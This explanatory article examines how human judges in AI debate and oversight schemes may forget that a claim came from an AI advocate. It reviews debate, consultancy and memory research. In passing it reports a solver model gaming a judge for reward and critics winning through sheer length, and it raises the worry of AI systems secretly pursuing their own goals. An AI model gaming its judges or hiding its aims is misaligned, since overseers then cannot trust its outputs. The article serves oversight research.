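# Source memory failures and human oversight of AI-generated arguments

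## Why does it matter whether a judge remembers who made a claim?

Source memory is a person's memory of where, when or from whom they got a claim. Psychologists distinguish it from item memory, which is memory of having seen or heard the claim before. A person can remember a claim but forget its source, as most people have experienced.

Forgetting who made a claim is an ordinary lapse, but it matters for AI safety because several proposals for supervising AI systems depend on human judges. These judges read arguments written by AI systems and decide what to believe. Often a judge's only reason to doubt a statement is that it came from an AI system with a side to defend. A judge who remembers the statement but forgets who made it loses that reason.

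### Judging answers that one cannot check

People can train an AI system on some tasks by showing it what to do. On others, they can't demonstrate the task but can judge the result. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where people can't judge the result either, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out flaws, but some of those flaws may not be real, and people may be unable to tell.

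The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines scalable oversight as the problem of rewarding AI systems correctly when humans cannot efficiently judge their behaviour. Scalable oversight methods are meant to turn a hard judgement into an easier one that people can make reliably. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate proposal, told interviewer Tom Reed that he expects the leading AI companies to rely on some version of it, alongside training for good character and a lot of monitoring.

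The need for reliable judges comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that would earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

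### From question to verdict to reward

In the version of debate that Irving and his co-authors proposed, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true thing, and that system wins while the other loses.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to research everything about both places, because each debater has a motive to raise whatever would hurt the other most. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".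 Irving and colleagues treat this as an open empirical question whose answer depends heavily on the judge.

Researchers who run experiments with human judges usually make one change, assigning the sides so that one debater must defend a wrong answer. Michael and his co-authors used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The judge began by giving a probability for each of two answers. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then everyone took turns until the judge chose to stop. The judge's final probabilities were the verdict. To encourage honest probabilities, the researchers scored the judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and they subtracted 0.05 for every extra round.

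As a comparison, Michael and colleagues also devised consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser, the consultant, whom they assign to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as one debater, so the judge gets the same amount of text per round as in debate, but no opponent objects. The researchers meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which one unreliable expert addresses one person who knows less. Consultancy is also close to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. In a milder form, open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it has reached.

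A verdict becomes a training signal when developers use it as a reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a model's verdicts this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of a language model solved a mathematics problem, another copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six votes out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Human judges don't have enough time for this, so Irving and his co-authors suggest training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. Each human verdict would then influence many rewards.

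The judge's mistakes spread in the same way. When the Google DeepMind team trained a solver with no critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning what the judge would wrongly accept. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but only after the team capped the length of critiques. In early runs without the cap, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. This kind of training tends to reinforce whatever sways the judge. The judge in that study was a fixed model that carried nothing from one debate into the next, which is impossible for a human judge.

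### Why an advocate's word is weak evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between rival authorities. He imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it after looking up and seeing that the stranger is wearing a blindfold, even though the stranger's words haven't changed.

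An AI advocate differs from the man in the blindfold in that it may know the truth perfectly well. What makes its word weak is that it would say the same thing either way. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, give the general rule in terms of probability:

odds after the assertion = odds before × P(assertion if the claim is true) ÷ P(assertion if the claim is false)

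The last two terms make up the likelihood ratio. Suppose a judge gives a claim a 40 per cent chance of being true. If the speaker is three times as likely to assert it when it is true as when it is false, hearing the assertion should raise that to about 67 per cent. If the speaker would assert it whether or not it is true, the ratio is one and the judge should stay at 40 per cent. The ratio is also close to one when a consultant assigned to defend an answer makes a claim that helps its side and that the judge cannot check.

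In a debate, however, an opponent who knows the subject has every incentive to attack a false claim, so a claim that nobody attacks gains some credibility. Michael and his co-authors suspect that the consultants in their experiment quoted more of the story than the debaters did because, without an opponent to challenge them, their claims counted for little unless they had quotes to support them. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, and if the training works they should end up honest. Heavy discounting would then throw away good information. But the judge's verdicts are supposed to make the debaters honest, so a judge who trusted them in advance would be assuming that the training had worked.

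So how much a judge should discount a claim depends on whether the speaker had a side to defend, whether an informed opponent was present, and whether that opponent objected. A judge who later remembers only that "an AI said so" has lost some of this information. Reputation is also little help in choosing between the debaters, because they are commonly copies of the same model. Goldman's layperson, by contrast, can ask which of two witnesses was really at the scene or has the better eyesight.

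### Arguments to check and assertions to trust

Remembering who made a claim matters more when the judge has to take the claim on trust, because the source is then most of the evidence for it. The source matters less when the judge can check the argument. If a debater points out that two figures in a table do not add up to the stated total, the judge can add them, and the debater's honesty makes no difference.

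Debate is meant to let the judge check as much of an argument as possible. Irving and his co-authors describe a judge who has never studied the branch of mathematics in dispute but can still see that a conclusion follows from three premises. The judge trusts the premises themselves because both debaters accept them. Debate does not help when the decisive fact stays hidden. As Irving and his co-authors note, no one can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

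Real arguments mix claims that a judge can accept without trusting the speaker with claims that rest on the speaker's word. In the science-fiction experiment, a debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified as genuine. The judge could rely on the words of a quotation without trusting the debater, but still had only the debater's word that the quotation was representative and that nothing elsewhere in the story overturned it. An average debate revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story.

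Judges also differ in how much checking they do. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic helped model judges on programming and logic problems only when they treated the critic's speech as a claim to verify, rather than summarising it as testimony, as some did. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed conversations from an earlier oversight experiment and suggest that human participants often answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. This can raise scores while the model is mostly right, but it leaves the answers that most need oversight unchecked.

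Forgetting who made a claim should matter less if the judge has checked the claim. A judge who checked a sum loses very little by forgetting who presented it, because the sum is right whoever presented it. But if a judge refused to trust an assertion and later forgets who made it, they may have no other reason to keep distrusting it.

### Minutes, weeks and months

A judge has little time to forget who made a claim within a single debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave each participant one debate in a session of about 15 minutes. In the science-fiction experiment, the judge had the whole transcript on the screen, with the speakers labelled and the quotations collected in a separate panel. A judge could still lose track in a very long debate, such as the 100-statement debate that Irving and his co-authors consider, in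 which the judge can only keep three statements in view at a time. However, the judge can scroll back to check who said what.

When a judge works across several sessions, over days or weeks, they usually no longer have the earlier transcript in front of them. The original proposal treats every debate as an independent game, and experimenters take care to keep debates independent. Michael and his co-authors let each participant judge only one question about any story, to stop information leaking between debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each person a single debate for the same reason. These precautions are sound for measuring the effect of one debate, but they also remove the conditions under which a judge could misremember an earlier one. People who judged for a living would return to the same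 subjects repeatedly, and the science-fiction study lists a judge's growing familiarity with a topic among the practical problems of collecting verdicts at scale. The evaluators in the main experiment by Recchia and his co-authors had something closer to a working schedule, answering 48 questions in just four fields over several weeks.

Over months, people use AI-written claims to set policy or to decide whether a system is safe to release. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a future in which AI agents do much of the research on AI safety. That research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Human reviewers would at first assemble this assessment themselves and later act more like a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant.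 Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch, since training selects for work that people approve of. They also warn that findings from agents with the same weights and training data may share the same mistakes. A reviewer who no longer knows which findings came from the same model cannot allow for that, and may count one error several times as independent support. Debate verdicts could also affect safety assessments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe because debate training made it honest, so the overall safety judgement would depend on the quality of many smaller judgements.

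### The patients who dropped out

An invented example shows what could go wrong between sessions. A judge works on debates about drug trials. In week 1, the question is whether a certain trial shows that a drug is safe. Some patients left the trial early, and the AI system defending the drug claims they left for unrelated reasons, such as moving to another city. If the drug had made those patients ill, the results from those who stayed would make it look safer than it is. The judge can check in the published report that patients left, but has no access to the records that would show why. The opposing system points out that the claim has no support. The judge knows that the defending system would have made the claim whether or not it was true, so the judge gives it no weight, but does not conclude that the drug made the patients leave.

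In week 5, the judge hears a debate about whether doctors should prescribe the same drug for longer periods. Neither debater mentions the patients who dropped out. No harm follows if the judge remembers the earlier claim and the reason for rejecting it, or has forgotten the claim entirely. But the judge may have a vague memory that the dropouts in the earlier trial had nothing to do with the drug, and forget that only an advocate said so, without support. The judge then treats the claim as background knowledge. The opposing debater, whose job is to attack false claims, can't attack this one because nobody makes it in the debate.

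Drift is the gradual loss of the discount that a judge first applied to a claim. It occurs only if the doubt fades faster than the claim. If both fade together, the judge in week 5 is merely uninformed. Whether drift is a real danger for human oversight therefore depends on whether the judge's rejection of a claim lasts as long as the memory of it.

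## How well do people remember that a claim came from an AI?

The judge in the drug-trial example has to remember where the advocate's claim about the dropouts came from, or at least that something was wrong with it, to keep giving it no weight in week 5. Psychologists were studying how people remember sources decades before language models existed. Two experiments published in 2026 included AI systems among the sources, and in both, people often failed to remember the AI's part.

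### Inferring a source from other clues

According to the source monitoring framework, a memory usually has no tag that marks it as something seen, heard, imagined or dreamed, so people infer its source from the details that come back with it and from their beliefs about what different sources are like. Psychologists call these inferences source monitoring. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the framework in *Source Monitoring*, and Johnson and Mitchell explain it in an encyclopedia entry of the same title.

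People judge where a memory came from partly by its perceptual detail, since a memory full of sights and sounds probably comes from a real event. They also use context, such as where they were at the time. Someone who recalls the effort of working an idea out will tend to conclude that they thought of it themselves. People also consider whether a source is plausible. In an example from Johnson and Mitchell, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day.

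Suppose it occurs to the judge in week 5 that the patients who dropped out had moved away. The judge may recall reading this on one side of a debate transcript, or searching the trial report for evidence and finding none. From either detail, the judge can work out that the claim came from the advocate. If the judge recalls neither, the thought seems like something they already know. Johnson and Mitchell note that people may attribute a memory without such details to inference, general knowledge or belief.

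People make most judgements about a claim's source quickly and without much thought. They take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences, and may then search for more details or reason about what could have happened. They make more errors if they were distracted when they encountered the claim, if they have little time to answer, or if the sources resemble each other. Resemblance is a particular problem with AI debaters because copies of one model write in the same style and appear in the same window.

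*Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) describes two earlier experiments in which distinguishing features helped people remember who had said what. In one, participants who knew the personal histories of two speakers recognised the speakers' sentences no better than other participants did, but were much better at saying which speaker had read each one. In the other, viewers watched three people make statements on either one television monitor or three. They recalled the statements equally well in both cases, but remembered better who had made them when there were three monitors. A judge who remembers the arguments in a debate well may therefore not remember as well who made them.

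### Remembering the wrong speaker, or no speaker

In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède described reading a story to a patient with severe amnesia. A few minutes later she could give some of its details, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the ideas had merely passed through her mind. She had source amnesia, which means remembering a fact but not where one learned it.

Schacter and his co-authors tested whether healthy people also show source amnesia when their memories are weak. They distinguished it from source forgetting, in which a person knows that a fact came up in the experiment but names the wrong speaker. Two experimenters read out invented facts about famous and fictitious people, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. Since the facts were false, participants could only have learned them in the experiment. The researchers mixed in questions with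 well-known answers so that "at school" or "from a newspaper" would seem a reasonable source for any answer.

Eight patients with severe memory disorders answered questions about facts they had heard seconds or minutes earlier. For 39 per cent of the facts they recalled, they did not remember that either experimenter had told them. The researchers then told 24 university students to remember who said what, and read them 54 invented facts. Half the students took the test after 20 minutes and half after a week.

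| | After 20 minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts recalled | 55% | 31% |
| Of those, credited to the right experimenter | 85% | 58% |
| Credited to the wrong experimenter | 12% | 36% |
| Credited to neither | 3% | 6% |

Even after a week, the students seldom forgot the occasion on which they had heard a fact, but they often confused which experimenter had read it. Schacter and colleagues suggest this was partly because each experimenter had read so many facts that thinking of the person did little to help sort them. Two AI debaters labelled A and B in case after case would pose the same difficulty. The researchers also thought that, after months or years, healthy people might show source amnesia as often as the patients did. Few Americans, for example, could say who first told them that George Washington was the first president.

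Mixing up two debaters can lead a judge to give a claim too much weight, even though both are advocates whose claims the judge should discount. A statement against the speaker's own side is much better evidence than one in its favour, because an advocate has no motive to invent it. If the judge comes to believe that the system attacking the drug said the patients had moved away, the judge will treat an unsupported claim as a concession and raise its likelihood ratio from about one to well above one. However, the judge has a clue that the students lacked, because the claim helps the drug's defender and its content therefore suggests who made it.

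### Separating memory from guessing

A person who has forgotten a source can still guess it correctly. With only two possible sources, random guesses would be right half the time, but people tend to guess the source they expect. *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, an experiment on source memory, gives this as the reason for not relying on raw scores, which mix memory with guessing.

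Researchers separate the two with multinomial processing tree models. A tree sets out the steps by which a person could reach each possible answer, with a probability at every fork. Researchers then find the probabilities that best reproduce how often people gave each answer. As *Adaptive memory* explains, the most widely used version for source memory has one tree for each type of item, including new items participants have never seen. The new items show how often people claim to recognise something when they don't.

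A small example shows why this matters. Someone recognises 100 claims that came from an AI and 100 that came from people. They truly remember the source of 30 claims in each group. For the other 70 they guess, and because they expect AI to be everywhere, they guess "AI" 80 per cent of the time. They label 30 + 56 = 86 of the AI claims correctly, but only 30 + 14 = 44 of the human ones. They seem to have an excellent memory for AI claims and a poor one for human claims, although the two are equal. Adding the two scores cancels out the guessing:

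source memory = share of AI claims labelled correctly + share of human claims labelled correctly − 1

Here that gives 0.86 + 0.44 − 1 = 0.30, the true figure. The shortcut works only if people remember both kinds of source equally well. Full tree models can work without that assumption when the test collects more kinds of answer.

The same reasoning changes how to read the results from Schacter's students. After a week, 64 per cent of their answers named the right experimenter, excluding the few that named neither. If students who had forgotten the speaker guessed evenly between the two, they remembered the speaker for about 28 per cent of these facts, compared with about 75 per cent after 20 minutes. Their recall of the facts fell less steeply, from 55 to 31 per cent. The figures are rough because each group had only 12 students, but they fit the pattern that drift requires, in which people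 forget the source faster than the claim.

### Trivia from AI and human websites

In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) used a tree model to test whether people register AI authorship when nobody draws their attention to it. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and gave them short descriptions of six websites. Three sites, such as ChatGPT, had AI-written content, and three, such as Wikipedia, had human-written content.

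Participants then read 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. The researchers chose statements that most people would be unsure about and assigned them to sites at random, so participants could not infer the source from the content. After another task, participants took an unannounced memory test. They saw the 84 statements mixed with 42 new ones and had to say which were new and which website each of the others had come from.

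Wrong answers can show whether people remember that a source was an AI. Someone who forgets that a fact about volleyball came from ChatGPT but remembers that it came from an AI will guess among the AI sites. They might answer "Gemini", but not "Wikipedia". If people confuse AI sites with each other more often than with human ones, they have remembered the category.

In the tree for a statement from an AI site, the participant either recognises the statement or does not. If they recognise it, they may also remember the exact site. If they have forgotten the site, they may still remember that it was an AI site, and pick one of the three. If they have forgotten that too, they guess a category and then a site. A participant who does not recognise the statement may call it new, or guess that it is old and then guess where it came from.

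Participants recognised the statements well, with an estimated probability of 0.79, but they almost never remembered the exact site (0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human ones). The probability of remembering the category, AI or human authorship, was 0.00 for AI statements and 0.12 for human ones. Together with the guessing rates, these estimates imply that participants assigned recognised AI statements to an AI site about 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, and recognised human statements to a human site about 57 per cent of the time. The difference between AI and human sites may be random variation, since the standard errors of the two category estimates are 0.06 and 0.05.

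Metzger and colleagues warn that participants may have ignored the sources. Participants could barely remember the individual websites either, and neither the cover story nor the instructions gave them a reason to try. If they never noticed which site they were reading, the experiment provides little evidence about AI in particular. The researchers planned a follow-up with American participants and more prominent sources to see whether people remember a source's category when the source is harder to miss.

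People do not always notice a label saying that a text came from an AI. *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, an online experiment, showed some participants a text with a label naming an AI as its source. When asked about it later, 58.5 per cent of these participants said that the text had given no source, and only about 35 per cent could say that the source was an AI. Many of them had probably never noticed the label, rather than noticed it and then forgotten the source.

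### Mistaking another's idea for one's own

People who forget the source of an idea sometimes think it was their own. Psychologists call this unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia. In the standard experiment, which Brown and Murphy introduced in 1989, members of a group take turns suggesting ideas, and later each person tries to list only their own.

People can also mistake a computer's contributions for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people alternated with a "computer partner" in finding words in puzzles, then tried to recall the words they had found themselves. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had, but the tasks were different, so the computer may not have been the cause. In three experiments reported in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people tried to remember all influenced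 this error, as the source monitoring framework would predict.

What people do with an idea also affects how well they remember its source. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead had participants imagine some of their group's ideas, think of improvements to others and hear a third set again. Participants later claimed the ideas they had improved as their own far more often than the rest.

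*Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) tested whether people claim ideas they have improved as their own because they tailored those ideas to their own lives. Students in groups of four suggested unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. They then wrote three improvements to some of the ideas, either for their own use or for an older adult's, and imagined some of the others without changing them. A week later they tried to list their own original ideas. Out of twelve ideas by other people in each condition, students wrongly claimed an average of about 1.4 that they had improved, 0.5 that they had imagined and 0.3 that they had not revisited. It made no difference whom the improvements were for.

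Perfect and Stark explain the result through source monitoring. Improving an idea takes the same kind of mental effort as inventing one, and people later take traces of that effort as a sign that the idea was theirs. In earlier experiments in the series, two rounds of improvement could raise the number of plagiarised ideas to 13 times the usual level. The effect grew with delay, and paying people to avoid the mistake did not remove it. In another experiment, participants worked with a partner whom the researchers presented as either an expert or a novice, and they claimed the expert's and the novice's ideas as their own equally often. A judge's low opinion of an AI advocate may therefore do little to stop the judge from mistaking its ideas for their own.

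### Ideas and sentences from a chatbot

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can remember what a chatbot contributed to their writing. They asked 184 people in Britain and the United States to suggest five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, using one to three keywords per solution. Participants worked alone on half of the problems and used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini on the other half, where the software only let them paste the chatbot's words and delete from them. They then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again using the chatbot for half of them.

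About a week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea, and then the wording, was their own or came with AI help. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study would test their memory of the earlier work.

| Idea | Sentence | Idea's source correct | Confidence about the idea | Sentence's source correct |
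|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |

Participants were worst at remembering an idea's source when the idea came from an AI but they had written the sentence about it themselves. They named the source correctly in only 37.7 per cent of these cases, below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. Their confidence was still 80 out of 100, and was slightly higher when they were wrong. A judge's confidence is therefore a poor test of whether an idea was their own.

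Zindulka and colleagues conclude that AI use impairs source memory, most of all in mixed workflows like this one. The test itself may explain part of the sharp drop. Participants saw the sentence but not the original keywords, and 58 per cent said they had used clues such as writing style to judge the source. Someone who recognises their own prose could easily infer that the idea was theirs too.

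The shortcut from the worked example gives a rough estimate of how much this mattered. It suggests that participants truly remembered an idea's source about 30 per cent of the time for sentences they wrote alone (0.924 + 0.377 − 1), and about 43 per cent for sentences written with the chatbot. Memory was limited in both cases, and only somewhat worse when people did the writing. Their guesses differed far more. Participants who had forgotten an idea's source would have guessed "AI" about 63 per cent of the time when the AI had helped with the sentence, but only about 11 per cent of the time when they had written it alone.

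This calculation assumes that people remember their own ideas and the AI's equally well, which may be false. Zindulka and colleagues fitted their own tree model and estimated source memory at 39 per cent for ideas and 62 per cent for sentences. But their model used a single guessing rate for ideas across all four workflows, so it could not detect a shift in guessing between them. If the rough calculation is right, writing about an AI's idea caused errors more by misleading the guesses of people who had forgotten its source than by making people forget the source.

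Knowing a subject well can also mislead people about where a claim came from. One participant remembered the ideas about ocean plastic as mostly their own because they knew a lot about the topic. The participant may have been right, but a judge with medical expertise could use the same reasoning to mistake an AI's statement about a drug for their own.

### Should judges put arguments in their own words?

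Judges often have to explain their verdicts, and restating the winning argument is a natural way to do so. This resembles the condition in which only 37.7 per cent of answers were right. Whether it is equally risky probably depends on how much the judge adds.

Zindulka's participants started with a few keywords and typically ended up with a sentence of about 26 words, so they had to work out what the idea would involve. Repeating an idea doesn't seem to have the same effect. In *Understanding unconscious plagiarism*, Elliman (2009) compared ideas that participants had improved with ideas that they had only read. A week later, only improving a partner's idea had made them more likely to claim it as their own. None of these experiments tested close paraphrase, which means rewording an idea without adding to it. Paraphrasing an idea probably carries less risk than improving it and more than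 reading it.

Besides paraphrasing an argument, careful judges supply missing steps, replace weak examples with better ones, or work out its strongest version before deciding whether it succeeds. These habits help them judge well, but they also count as improvement in Perfect and Stark's sense, so a judge who repairs an AI's argument and then accepts it may later remember the conclusion as their own. Zindulka and colleagues point out that people who mistake AI-written parts of a document for their own work may trust the document more than it deserves.

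Restating a claim that one rejects could have the opposite effect. A judge might write that the defending system says the patients moved away but offers no evidence. That sentence records the speaker, the claim and the objection together, and the judge has also thought through the objection. People usually recognise material they produced themselves better than material they only read, so writing down the reason for a rejection could help the rejection last. The risk is greater if the judge's summary says only that the patients moved away, because it doesn't mark the claim as doubtful and a week later will look like the judge's own prose. The experiments on unconscious plagiarism asked people to work with ideas, not to reject them, so they don't show how much difference writing down a rejection makes.

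### Judges who know that the source matters

Judges in an oversight protocol are better placed to remember AI authorship than Metzger's quiz players, so the near-zero memory for it in that experiment is a poor guide to how judges would do. Judges know from the start that AI systems wrote the arguments and that this affects how much to trust them. They also spend minutes on a dispute, while the quiz players spent seconds on a trivia statement.

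Schacter's students are a closer match, because the experimenters told them to remember who said what. After a week, they attributed 94 per cent of the facts they recalled to one of the two experimenters. By analogy, a judge who recalls a claim a week after a debate and stops to ask where it came from will usually know it came from the debate.

The figure for the students is probably too optimistic for judges at work, especially over months. The students had the help of a direct question about the source of every fact, and both experimenters were in the room. In week 5, nobody asks the judge where the belief about the dropouts came from. The belief comes up while the judge is thinking about something else, and the judge may not see it as a memory that needs a source. People can take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences, but only if they realise there is something to check.

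Judges also have more to remember than participants in the two AI experiments, who only had to remember whether an AI had been involved. If every argument a judge sees in a week comes from an AI, the judge also has to remember which side made a claim and whether anyone checked it. Checked and unchecked claims appear in the same transcript and in much the same style, and people confuse similar sources most.

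A single memory can combine checked and unchecked information. The judge in the drug debate could confirm that patients had left the trial, but not why. By week 5, the judge may remember as a single fact that some patients left because they moved away, and have a real memory of checking. The judge checked only that patients left, but remembering the check could make the reason seem verified too. In Zindulka's mixed workflows, one part of each item similarly came from the person and another from the AI, and participants got the source wrong most often in those cases.

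AI claims can also change how people understand a problem before they forget the source. In *When Hallucinations Travel*, researchers gave participants standard information about medications and an AI's reply containing false claims of varying severity, then asked them to choose a medication. In the first of two studies, with 295 participants, more severe falsehoods changed how people understood one of the risks. Remembering that a claim came from an AI may not undo its effect on how someone understands a drug.

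Forgetting a source doesn't by itself make anyone believe a claim. A judge might forget who said that the patients moved away and still be unconvinced that they did. To find out whether belief rises as people forget the source, researchers have to measure both belief and memory. They have done this for decades in studies of the sleeper effect, a delayed rise in the influence of a message that people first discounted.

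## Does a discounted message gain influence as time passes?

In the drug-trial example, a sleeper effect would mean that the advocate's claim about the dropouts influences the judge more in week 5 than in week 1, even though nobody has offered new support for it. Social psychologists have looked for this effect since the 1940s and argued for decades about whether it exists. The evidence suggests that it does but is small on average. It occurs mainly when people think carefully about a message and learn only afterwards why they should doubt it.

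To test for a sleeper effect, researchers show people a message with a discounting cue, which is any information that gives a reason to doubt the message, such as an untrustworthy author or an editor's disclaimer. They measure agreement soon afterwards and again later. Suppose people who see no message rate a proposal at 50 out of 100 both times, while people who read a message from a distrusted source rate the proposal at 55 and later at 62. That is an absolute sleeper effect, because agreement rose by more than it did among people who saw no message. If those readers had stayed at 55 while readers of the same message from a trusted source fell from 70 to 56, the effect would be only relative, because the trusted message would have lost influence while the distrusted one stayed the same.

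### From an army film to a doubtful effect

During the Second World War, the US Army showed soldiers a series of propaganda films called *Why We Fight*. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949) asked soldiers for their opinions either five days or nine weeks after they watched one of the films, and compared them with soldiers who had not seen it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) reports that the difference between viewers and non-viewers was larger after nine weeks, and that the viewers' own opinions had moved further in the film's direction.

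Hovland and his co-authors offered four explanations. The one that shaped later research was that people forget where they heard something faster than they forget what they heard. If so, soldiers who distrusted the film because the army made it would lose their reason for resisting it once they forgot its source. The study could not test this, because it compared viewers with non-viewers and did not vary the source.

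In 1951, Hovland and Weiss gave people messages on four topics, including antihistamines and whether to build atomic submarines, and credited each message to a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. The trusted sources persuaded more people at first. Four weeks later, according to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook summary of the data, the source's credibility no longer made a difference. Agreement with the distrusted messages had risen by between 0.13 and 0.32 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), depending on the topic. Psychologists conventionally call a change of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Given the size of the groups, none of the four increases was large enough to rule out chance.

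Most participants could still say who had written the message, which counted against the idea that they had forgotten the source. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people remember the source but stop connecting it with the message.

Researchers also began to accept weaker evidence. In 1953 Weiss proposed counting it as a sleeper effect if the gap in agreement between trusted and distrusted messages narrowed, even if agreement with the distrusted message never rose. That made the effect much easier to find, since agreement usually fades and a trusted message starts with more of it. In an unpublished 1971 paper, Cook looked for an actual rise in 13 experiments and found hardly any evidence of one. Capon and Hulbert (1973) concluded that the effect was so unreliable that researchers would do better to assume it did not exist. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) ran seven tests with 656 people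 and found relative sleeper effects, in which the gap narrows, but no absolute one, in which agreement with the distrusted message rises.

### Giving the reason for doubt last

Gruder and colleagues replied in 1978 that most of these experiments had not tested the effect fairly. They set out four conditions for a fair test. The message must be persuasive on its own, and the discounting cue must at first cancel all of that persuasion. People must then stop connecting the cue with the message, and this must happen while the message can still persuade them. Gruder and colleagues found sleeper effects only when they met these conditions.

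Participants read a long article against the four-day working week, underlined its main arguments, and only then saw a note declaring the article false. Most earlier researchers had named the untrustworthy source before the message.

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) tested whether this order mattered. The researchers initially suspected that the effect was real but too small for ordinary experiments to detect, so they built a computerised procedure that could show one person dozens of short messages in an hour. Some messages praised fictitious brands and named either the manufacturer or the magazine *Consumer Reports* as the source. Others took positions on policy, such as opposing statehood for Puerto Rico. The number of other screens a participant worked through before giving an opinion determined the delay, which lasted minutes at most.

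The first four experiments put the source above the message, and none produced a sleeper effect. In the seventh, the researchers named the manufacturer two screens after its message, and agreement rose significantly with delay. The rise disappeared when they repeated this experiment almost exactly. They ran 26 tests across the 16 computerised experiments. Five tests showed a significant sleeper effect, and in four of those the cue came after the message. The average effect was 0.065 when the cue came after the message and −0.016 when it came before or alongside it.

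The experiments also show how hard it is to make a message and a doubt about it cancel out. When the researchers asked participants to write down the best argument in each message, the messages became more persuasive and participants stopped paying attention to who had written them. Adding a question about how trustworthy the source was restored the doubt, but participants then resisted messages from good sources as well, and there were signs that this resistance also wore off. Pratkanis and his co-authors suspect that the question reminded people that someone was trying to persuade them. A judge who has to rate each debater's honesty might similarly become wary of every debater, and that wariness might also fade.

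In their seventeenth experiment, Pratkanis and colleagues reused the article on the four-day week and had 400 students read it on paper. An editor's note said that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false and that the opposite was true. Some students read the note before the article and others after it. Six weeks later an interviewer telephoned them, supposedly for an unrelated university survey, and reached 294.

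At first, students who had read the note last agreed with the article about as little as students who had never read the article. Their agreement rose significantly over the six weeks, an effect of 0.30. A 300-word version of the article produced a smaller rise of 0.23, which could have been chance. Students who had read the note first showed no rise. However, the early note had also done less to stop the article from persuading them, so its only advantage was that its effect lasted.

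### Forgetting, dissociation or differential decay

Psychologists have proposed three main accounts of what happens in the weeks between the two measurements. The accounts differ on what a person who shows the effect can still remember.

According to the forgetting account, the person has forgotten the discounting cue altogether. Most participants in Hovland and Weiss's 1951 study could still name the source, which counts against this account. But Kumkale and Albarracín point out that Hovland and Weiss pooled their memory data across four topics, at most two of which showed any hint of a sleeper effect. The people who remembered the source may therefore not have been the ones who came to agree more with the message. Memory for the cue was certainly poor in the study of the four-day week. After six weeks, half of the students who had read the article mentioned the experiment when asked where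 they had come across the topic, but only 8.4 per cent could recall what the editor's note said.

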